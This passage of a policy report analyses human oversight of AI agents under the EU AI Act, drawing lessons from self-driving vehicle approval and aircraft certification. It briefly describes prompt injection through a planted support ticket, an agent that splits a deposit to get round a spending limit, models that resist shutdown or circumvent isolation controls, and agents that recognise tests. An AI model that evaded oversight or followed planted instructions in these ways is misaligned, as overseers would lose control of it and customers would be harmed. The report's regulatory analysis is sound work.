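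The last item is the ability to intervene, or to use a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The scoring tool is always in a safe state, because it does nothing between scores. The agent may be partway through moving a customer's debt from another lender. If an officer stops it after it closes the old credit line but before it opens the new one, the customer has no credit. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that undoing an agent's work requires a known safe state to return to, and that people must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch. The second point seems true of automatic kill switches, but an officer can press a manual one whenever something looks wrong.

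Stopping an agent quickly is at least technically possible. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is also built to stop all output if it fails. The lending agent would take about six more actions in 35 seconds, which a bank could probably clean up. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. If an officer took an hour to notice the problem, the agent would already have taken 600 actions. OpenAI's figure is for jobs on its own research infrastructure, so it doesn't show that a bank could stop a rented agent as fast, or that the bank's customers' accounts would be in order afterwards.

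### What the deployer has to do

Besides appointing overseers, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, adds that deployers must make sure the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The bank can check the form it feeds into the scoring tool, but the agent collects its own input from emails and documents, some of which may come from people who want to mislead it. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data.

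The duty to monitor depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions recommend reviewing a sample of decisions once a week, a bank that does so has arguably met this duty, regardless of what the agent did between reviews.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the bank has to implement the provider's oversight measures, but VDE counts this among the deployer's tasks. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and three colleagues note that deployers must take suitable technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. If the instructions require an officer to approve every loan above €5,000, ignoring them looks like a breach. The gap is probably widest where the instructions are vague.

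### Following an agent in real time

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that nobody can follow an agent as it works. The lending agent takes 4,800 actions in an eight-hour day. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each, checking a day's actions would take 40 hours, so the bank would need five officers to supervise a system it bought to save their time. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, which are sold mainly on their ability to work without much supervision.

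The bank could instead ask officers to approve only the important actions. Kaptein and colleagues think this is valuable but not enough. A company with many agents will generate more requests than people can properly review, and a violation may already have happened by the time a request arrives. Someone can also manipulate an agent into reaching the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions.

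Evidence on how users oversee agents in practice is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which is closer to what Article 14 describes. However, programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, so a bank would be unwise to copy this approach.

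The same study judged only 0.8% of a wider sample of agents' actions to be irreversible. At that rate, an officer overseeing the lending agent would have to approve about five actions an hour, which one person could do carefully. The figure relies on an AI model's classification of the actions, and a lending agent probably takes irreversible actions more often than most agents. Still, it suggests that prior approval can work if companies reserve it for irreversible actions.

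### An assumption or a condition of sale

Article 14 of the Act says high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them. This gives the Act's defenders a better reply than critics allow, because the article sets a requirement rather than describing how AI works. As with the rule about falling lift cars, a product that fails the requirement is unlawful to sell, including an agent for a high-risk use that nobody can follow or halt.

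The article also does not prescribe one kind of supervision. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to apply. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification. Two people must confirm the result separately, unless an exception for police or border control applies. In other cases, a provider can choose approval steps, alarms, spending limits or later review, as long as the oversight is effective.

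Matching oversight to autonomy can mean watching an agent more closely or limiting what it can do. Safin and Balta distinguish autonomy, which is how far an agent works without people, from agency, which is what it can see and change. They consider it reasonable to let an agent work alone if it can only read documents, or to give it a lot of power if a person directs each step. An agent that works alone and can make payments faces the highest barriers to deployment. The lending agent's provider would therefore have to add approval steps or remove the agent's power to make payments.

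This defence of Article 14 is weaker in practice, because the provider has to give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and, for most uses in Annex III, judges for itself whether it has done enough. The defence also works only if the system doesn't act against its overseers. Article 14 contains nothing about a system that hides its actions or gets round the stop button. The duty to look for unexpected performance comes closest, but an overseer can check only the records she receives. The charge that the EU assumed a passive system is too broad, since Article 14 can cover systems that take actions, but lawmakers do seem to have assumed that the system wouldn't resist oversight.

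### Deciding before and after the run

Baum and colleagues try to work out what effective oversight of an agent would involve. Their main example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group head would not want this, but she could have watched every refusal as it happened and found nothing to correct.

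They conclude that she should put most of her effort into the time before and after each run. Beforehand she writes a "normative agenda", a document that sets out the terms on which the agent may act. Afterwards she compares the agent's logs with the agenda and revises it, perhaps to give supervision priority. An agenda has four kinds of content, which for the lending agent might look like this:

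| Part of the agenda | Example for the lending agent |
| --- | --- |
| Purposes | Decide on small loans within two days, and put accuracy before speed |
| Limits on authority | Read only the documents applicants have shared; never contact an employer |
| Considerations | Treat people with irregular incomes fairly; keep their finances confidential |
| Escalation triggers | Call an officer when documents conflict, or when refusals in one district rise sharply |

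People still intervene during the run, but mainly when a trigger alerts them. The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machines, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts. Managers also tend to set goals for their staff and assess the results later. But employees pick up much of what an organisation values without being told, and a manager can ask them whether they understand. Baum and colleagues don't think anyone can rely on this with an agent, so the supervisor has to write her expectations down.

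Software has to enforce part of the agenda while the agent is running. Kaptein and colleagues propose a program outside the agent that checks each new action against everything the agent has done so far. It could allow the lending agent to read confidential files and send emails, but block external emails once the agent has read such a file. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments. If it works, people will write the rules that the software uses to monitor the agent in real time.

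It isn't obvious that oversight of this kind satisfies Article 14, which requires effective oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues answer that each run has its own planning and review, so both happen while the system is in service. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, partly supports them, since it accepts that human oversight can take place before deployment as well as in real time. But its definition requires at least one person who actively monitors the system and can intervene, so a written agenda alone wouldn't be enough, and Baum and colleagues don't claim it would.

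Baum and colleagues match their proposal to four of the five abilities in Article 14 but leave out the fifth, awareness of automation bias. The omission is unfortunate because a manager can trust a weekly log as uncritically as a loan officer trusts a score. They do discuss a related danger they call the "illusion of control", where agendas and review records satisfy an inspector without changing what the agent does. They admit that their framework makes this easier to recognise but doesn't prevent it.

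A bigger limitation is that their analysis of responsibility covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They acknowledge that it would need further work to cover supervisors that are institutions. Most organisations that use high-risk AI are institutions, such as banks, employers and public authorities. They also leave open whether a bank that writes its own agenda might modify the agent enough for the bank to take on a provider's duties.

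Baum and colleagues are sympathetic to Article 14, but their approach works only if the agent can act on the reasons in the agenda, people can compare its actions with those reasons, and revisions to the agenda change its behaviour. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not yet met. If this kind of oversight is necessary and current agents can't support it, they argue, companies should defer high-risk uses until agents can support it. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. Both groups think the Act can accommodate agents in principle, but their arguments imply that it would keep many current agents out of high-risk work.

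### The draft standard and agents that evade oversight

Providers will learn much of what "effective" oversight means from a European standard. In early 2026 the standards committee still planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in one draft, prEN 18229-1, but it has since split the document. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists prEN 18229-1 as "Part 1: Logging", and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the oversight draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. Some official guidance is now out of date, including a guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), which still refers readers to Part 1. A provider that follows Part 3 while it is a draft gets no presumption of conformity.

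The drafters evidently don't expect people to watch everything. The contents list from DIN includes "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict", with separate headings for reviewing actions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. Another heading is "Reaction timeframe", and aircraft certification also considers pilots' reaction times. A further heading covers testing for automation bias, which seems more demanding than the awareness that Article 14 requires.

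No heading mentions a system that evades oversight. Nannini and colleagues see such evasion as a specific risk for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. If interventions stop an agent from finishing its tasks and earning the reward, training may favour behaviour that avoids intervention, although nobody intended this. Researchers have reported models that resisted shutdown or monitoring, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own models circumvented controls meant to isolate them.

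The draft has a section on identifying risk scenarios, and the committee could require providers to include evasion there. The lending agent's provider would then have to show, for example, that the agent can't edit its own log and that the bank's payment system, not the agent, enforces the spending limit. It also matters who starts a review. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it judges that it needs help. An agent that avoids oversight could never escalate, but it would still have to stop at the checkpoint.

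Inspectors would also need a way to check that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that this is harder than checking documentation or accuracy, which inspectors can assess using standards and quality thresholds. An inspector could hide twenty wrongful payments among a day's 4,800 actions and count how many the loan officer stopped in time. This would fairly test the officer and the tools the provider gave her, but it wouldn't show whether she would notice payments the agent itself had disguised.

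## What the approval of self-driving vehicles shows

Vehicle regulators faced the problem of inattentive overseers before AI agents existed. A person with nothing to do behind the wheel soon stops watching the road, and inspectors cannot create real hazards in traffic to test whether the person notices them. Regulators eventually agreed to approve cars with no overseer on board, provided that the car can detect when it should stop driving and bring itself to a halt. Because cars are products, and the EU checks them more strictly than toys, these approvals are a good test of how far product law can cover a machine that acts by itself.

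### A stated domain and a safe stop

In the EU, a carmaker can't sell a new model until a national authority has examined the design, tested examples of it and granted type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them afterwards. Both systems developed around human drivers. Manufacturers were responsible for parts such as the brakes, while licences and traffic offences dealt with bad driving. When software does the driving, however, bad driving becomes a fault in the product.

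Nobody can test a car on every road in every kind of weather, so regulators let the manufacturer limit the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. These conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day, are called the operational design domain. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the domain, but the car must recognise the domain's limits and anticipate leaving it.

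A shuttle might have approval to carry patients around a hospital campus in dry weather. If it starts to snow, the shuttle must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing gently and stopping in the safest place it can find. It must also warn its remote operator, if it has one. It may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The operator can order the shuttle to stop but may not drive it.

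The domain resembles the "intended purpose" in the AI Act, since the manufacturer defines both. But an intended purpose is a statement in the provider's documents that a customer can ignore, whereas the shuttle has to detect the edge of its domain while driving and stop there.

Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. Levels 0 and 1 cover ordinary cars and simple aids such as cruise control.

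| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system can't continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial | The driver, all the time | The driver takes over at once |
| 3, conditional | The system, within its domain | The system asks the driver to take over |
| 4, high | The system, within its domain | The system stops the car safely |
| 5, full | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system stops the car safely |

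The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to lawyers, because the person in the driving seat may then stop paying attention.

### Three sets of rules

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took that step first. United Nations treaty records show it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version covered only highways and speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. In practice, this limited its use to traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

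When the lane-keeping system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. Under the regulation from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, the car must then suspend whatever the driver was watching on its screens. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The EU's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that need no driver: those that carry people or goods within a fixed area, those that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Some of its requirements are pass-or-fail tests. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who walks out in plain view. But the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management,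 checks its safety argument and tests selected claims. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout the system's life.

The EU also limited each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the Commission set extra safety requirements for self-parking cars, which travel at no more than 30 km/h, so that it could lift the cap for them first.

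In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. They require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries without type approval, but each country must decide whether to write it into national law. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not do so.

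Both versions rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer lists the hazards, explains how it has dealt with each and shows why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also monitor its cars on the road and report safety problems to the authorities. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds, so the approval authority's staff must find the weak points in an argument written by people who know the system far better than they do, which is harder than measuring a braking distance.

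### Why driving alone can't prove safety

Regulators accept arguments partly because nobody can prove a car safe just by driving it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles a proof would take. If a car has a small chance r of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ʳⁿ. To be confident to degree C that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough clean miles that a car with rate r would have managed them with a probability of only 1 − C. This gives

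n = −ln(1 − C) / r

American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

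Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars have an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers. Robotaxi companies therefore have good evidence on injuries but weak evidence on deaths. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. But even if nobody had died in those miles, the researchers could have concluded only that the death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

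The EU regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, and aircraft certification uses targets of the same kind. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet the target. That would take more than two years, even if it registered its full 1,500 vehicles and ran them without a break.

The formula also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every month is testing a new driver each time. It can argue that most of the earlier miles still count, but it then has to explain why the update didn't make the car worse, which those miles can't show.

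### Filling the driver's seat

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated this requirement as met, without naming any person or thing as the driver, while a car uses an automated system that complies with the relevant technical and traffic rules.

The American regulator, NHTSA, was bolder and agreed to treat a self-driving system as the driver. Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but federal standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In a letter to the company, NHTSA (2016) reasoned that no occupant could drive the car and that the driver should be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". In the same paragraph, NHTSA classed the system as an item of motor vehicle equipment. It evidently saw no contradiction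 in regulating the system as both part of a product and its driver, and it didn't need a theory of machine minds to do so.

The decision achieved less than the headlines suggested. One standard required the brakes to be operated by foot, which a computer can't do, so NHTSA said it would have to change the rule or grant an exemption. Another required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the computer was the driver but had no way to test whether a light was visible to it, so it couldn't conclude that the car complied. Consumer Watchdog objected to calling the technology a driver at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016). The transport secretary replied, in effect, that manufacturers still had to prove their cars safe. The letter interpreted equipment standards and didn't settle who would pay for a crash or answer for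 a traffic offence.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with that question more directly. Before a car may drive itself on the road, a company must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity" and be responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute and have the money and ability to meet its duties. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but must still take over when the car issues a valid request. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice.

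### Cruise, and the school buses

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet under the car. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. If it had recognised a frontal collision, the car would have stayed where it was.

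Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, and it is unclear whether the EU's regulation would have prevented it. After a crash, the regulation requires a car to aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the safest possible place, and allows the car to drive on if it passes its own checks. A car that has assessed the crash incorrectly might still pass them.

Cruise's conduct afterwards did more damage to the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it had hired found that Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging and relied on a video with connection problems to show it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to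 influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Regulators could never take all human drivers who share a bad habit off the road, but they stopped Cruise's whole fleet within about three weeks of the crash because one company ran every car and needed a permit.

The latest American investigations concern Waymo. In October 2025 NHTSA began looking into reports that its cars drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles whose software it had already updated. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895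 of them because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Waymo in January 2026 after one of the company's cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. In June the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis that might drive past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). None of this shows that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on average. But a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a regulator that looked only at crash rates would have missed that Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a rule that exists to protect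 children.

### What would work for AI agents

The British requirement for a named company is the easiest to copy. When the office agent split a €30,000 deposit to get round a spending limit, four companies could each blame another. A law modelled on the Automated Vehicles Act would have required one of them to accept responsibility for the agent's conduct before the agent could spend any money. That company would probably want to control which tools customers connected to the agent, much as a carmaker would refuse to take responsibility for a car whose owner had replaced the brakes.

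Incident reporting would also carry over, and the school-bus case suggests that companies should report breaches of a system's limits as well as injuries. The Cruise case shows that reporting needs heavy penalties for concealment and some independent source of evidence. The EU requires driverless cars to record events such as collisions and emergency stops, and the records must be protected against tampering. An AI agent's log would need the same protection, including against tampering by the agent itself.

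A stated domain would suit some agents. The limits on the lending agent's authority could serve as its domain, if it had to stop whenever a case fell outside them. Defining a domain for a general office agent is harder, because customers buy it to do whatever comes up, and a narrow domain would remove much of what makes it worth buying. Carmakers accepted narrow domains, beginning with traffic jams and car parks, because they had no other legal way to sell driverless cars. The AI Act doesn't put the same pressure on providers of most agents.

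Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because many copies can run at once. The lending agent would need to take about 3 million actions without causing harm to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million of its actions is harmful. One copy working normal days would take over 600 days, but a thousand copies could finish in a day. The result would mean little if the agent behaved differently in tests. Car regulators have faced this problem since at least 2015, when American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The EU responded by adding tests on real roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who ordered it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so investigators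 may have no such code to find.

Of the vehicle rules' requirements, the safe stop transfers least well to AI agents. A stationary car is usually harmless, and even then Cruise's software moved the car at the wrong moment. The lending agent can do harm by stopping halfway through a transaction. The vehicle rules also rely on the driving system to carry out its own minimal risk manoeuvre. That is reasonable for a car, which may misjudge the snow but has shown no sign of trying to keep driving. Providers can't rely on an agent that might evade a shutdown to stop itself, so the stop would have to be outside the model, like the other controls Nadella recommends.

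## What the certification of aircraft automation shows

An airliner has to keep flying when its automation can't cope, whereas a self-driving car can usually pull over. Aviation regulators therefore want evidence, before an airliner carries passengers, that its systems will almost never fail in a way that brings it down. Their methods have a very good record. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by NASA and ten aviation authorities, airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. They carried out the review because two crashes of the new 737 MAX had involved the same software.

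### How aircraft software gets approved

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design. For every function of the aircraft, the manufacturer has to ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. The answer puts the failure in a severity class, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first of the two crashes, explains the classes and applies these limits:

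| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft can't fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | Safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew may be too busy to work accurately | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, or the crew has much more to do | 1 in 100,000 |

Minor failures may happen more often.

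For parts that wear out, engineers can calculate whether a design meets the limit. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, and a backup computer running the same program contains the same mistake.

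Testing would take too long to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand test computers running day and night would need about 340 years. KNKT mentions that Boeing's 737s flew some 240 million hours in 17 years, and at that pace they would need about two centuries.

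Regulators therefore examine how the manufacturer wrote the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure the software could contribute to, with A for catastrophic failures. The manufacturer starts with what the system must do, breaks this down into detailed requirements, and links each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. An inspector can ask which requirement any line of code serves, and the manufacturer must justify or remove code that serves none. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in the program's logic can change the result by itself. For example, if a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only when the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling, the tests must show that the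 panels stay down when either condition is not met.

Nobody can calculate whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators accept very careful development instead of a measured failure rate.

### Why learned systems break the chain

A manufacturer that wants a neural network to find the runway in camera pictures can easily write that requirement. But training the network on a large set of pictures adjusts millions of numerical weights, and no particular weight recognises runways in the rain, so an inspector can't trace the requirement to a specific part of the network. Tests of the program's logic also lose their value, because the code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and processing a single picture may run nearly all of it. The manufacturer could pass those tests and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle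 a new picture.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that requirements may not fully describe what such a system does. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. It therefore also wants evidence of how the manufacturer selected and labelled the data, and of whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. The manufacturer must also show that the model copes with inputs it hasn't seen before. Inspectors can check this evidence, but good training pictures only make good behaviour likely, and showing that failures are extremely rare would again take more testing than anyone can do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still describes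 uncertainty about how to confidently certify uses such as autonomous flight control.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software involved in the two crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional code without machine learning. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled with its nose high. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It also made the MAX feel enough like older 737s that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

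In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2012 Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser unexpectedly and watching how pilots recovered. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". This class didn't require Boeing to do a fault tree analysis, which works out how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. The class also allowed MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, although the aircraft had two.

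In 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed a stronger correction at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two activations that the pilots didn't correct could now push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing reviewed the hazard and left it in the same class. KNKT found that the simulator tests had never covered the full 2.5 degrees, or a faulty sensor that sets off several other alarms at once. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would correct each one.

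The whole analysis depended on that assumption. Boeing followed FAA guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds. The probability calculations left out human error, in effect treating the crew as a safeguard that never fails. The crew also didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked in the background and pilots weren't expected to encounter it, and the FAA agreed.

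On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric control. They landed safely but left much of what had happened out of the aircraft's log.

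The following morning another crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. A stall warning shook the captain's control column continuously, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS started once the flaps were up. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds. On older 737s this would have interrupted an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. When he corrected the stabiliser with a switch, MCAS could start again five seconds later. He kept the aircraft under control in this way until he handed over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the 75 that regulations allow, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

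The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a case. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after another angle-of-attack sensor failed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports 189 deaths in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia, 346 in all.

### Who had checked MCAS

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the work on the MAX to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. JATR found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and it noted signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the checking. It didn't object to delegation itself, which most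 aviation authorities practise. Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the higher limit but didn't update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the change.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for MCAS. KNKT concluded that, given Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, the use of a single sensor had met all certification requirements. MCAS also did what Boeing had designed it to do when the sensor reading was high. The mistake was in MCAS's requirements, so an inspector who traced the code back to them would have found no mismatch.

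KNKT's arithmetic shows how much depended on the severity class. The MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, and one sensor had failed, a rate of one failure per million sensor-hours. That rate is low enough for a failure classed as major but ten times too high for one classed as hazardous. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single event, but if Boeing had classed the failure as hazardous, it would probably have had to use both sensors. Boeing classed it as major because it trusted the pilots to cope.

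Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from the two sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column. According to HSToday, the FAA kept responsibility for checking these changes before it recertified the MAX in November 2020.

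### What regulators now allow learned systems to do

EASA sorts AI in aviation by how the work is divided between the system and the person using it.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1, assistance | Helps someone gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
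| 2, cooperation | Makes decisions or acts automatically | Oversees it |
| 3, advanced automation | Carries out the operation | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

EASA has had guidance for levels 1 and 2 since March 2024, and says it already applies this guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design with features that the ordinary rules don't cover. This opens a way to approve safety-related AI that supports pilots or air traffic controllers, one project at a time.

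Level 3 is much further off. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance for systems whose human user may be remote or absent. The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning for the first time. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

EASA's binding rules are still at the proposal stage. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, so in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications that carry the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to each field of aviation. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described the first as a proposal and did not mention a second.

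The FAA published its own roadmap in July 2024, with no dates in it, and doesn't appear to have replaced it. In the roadmap, the FAA concedes that aviation has no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The Air Current notes that the FAA emphasizes treating AI as a tool rather than a human. The FAA evidently doesn't see this as a reason for lighter oversight. According to Urban Air Mobility News, it plans to be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel. That would be closer involvement than it had with MCAS.

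### What carries over to AI agents

Aviation is a good model for organising the oversight of AI agents and a poor one for proving that an agent is safe.

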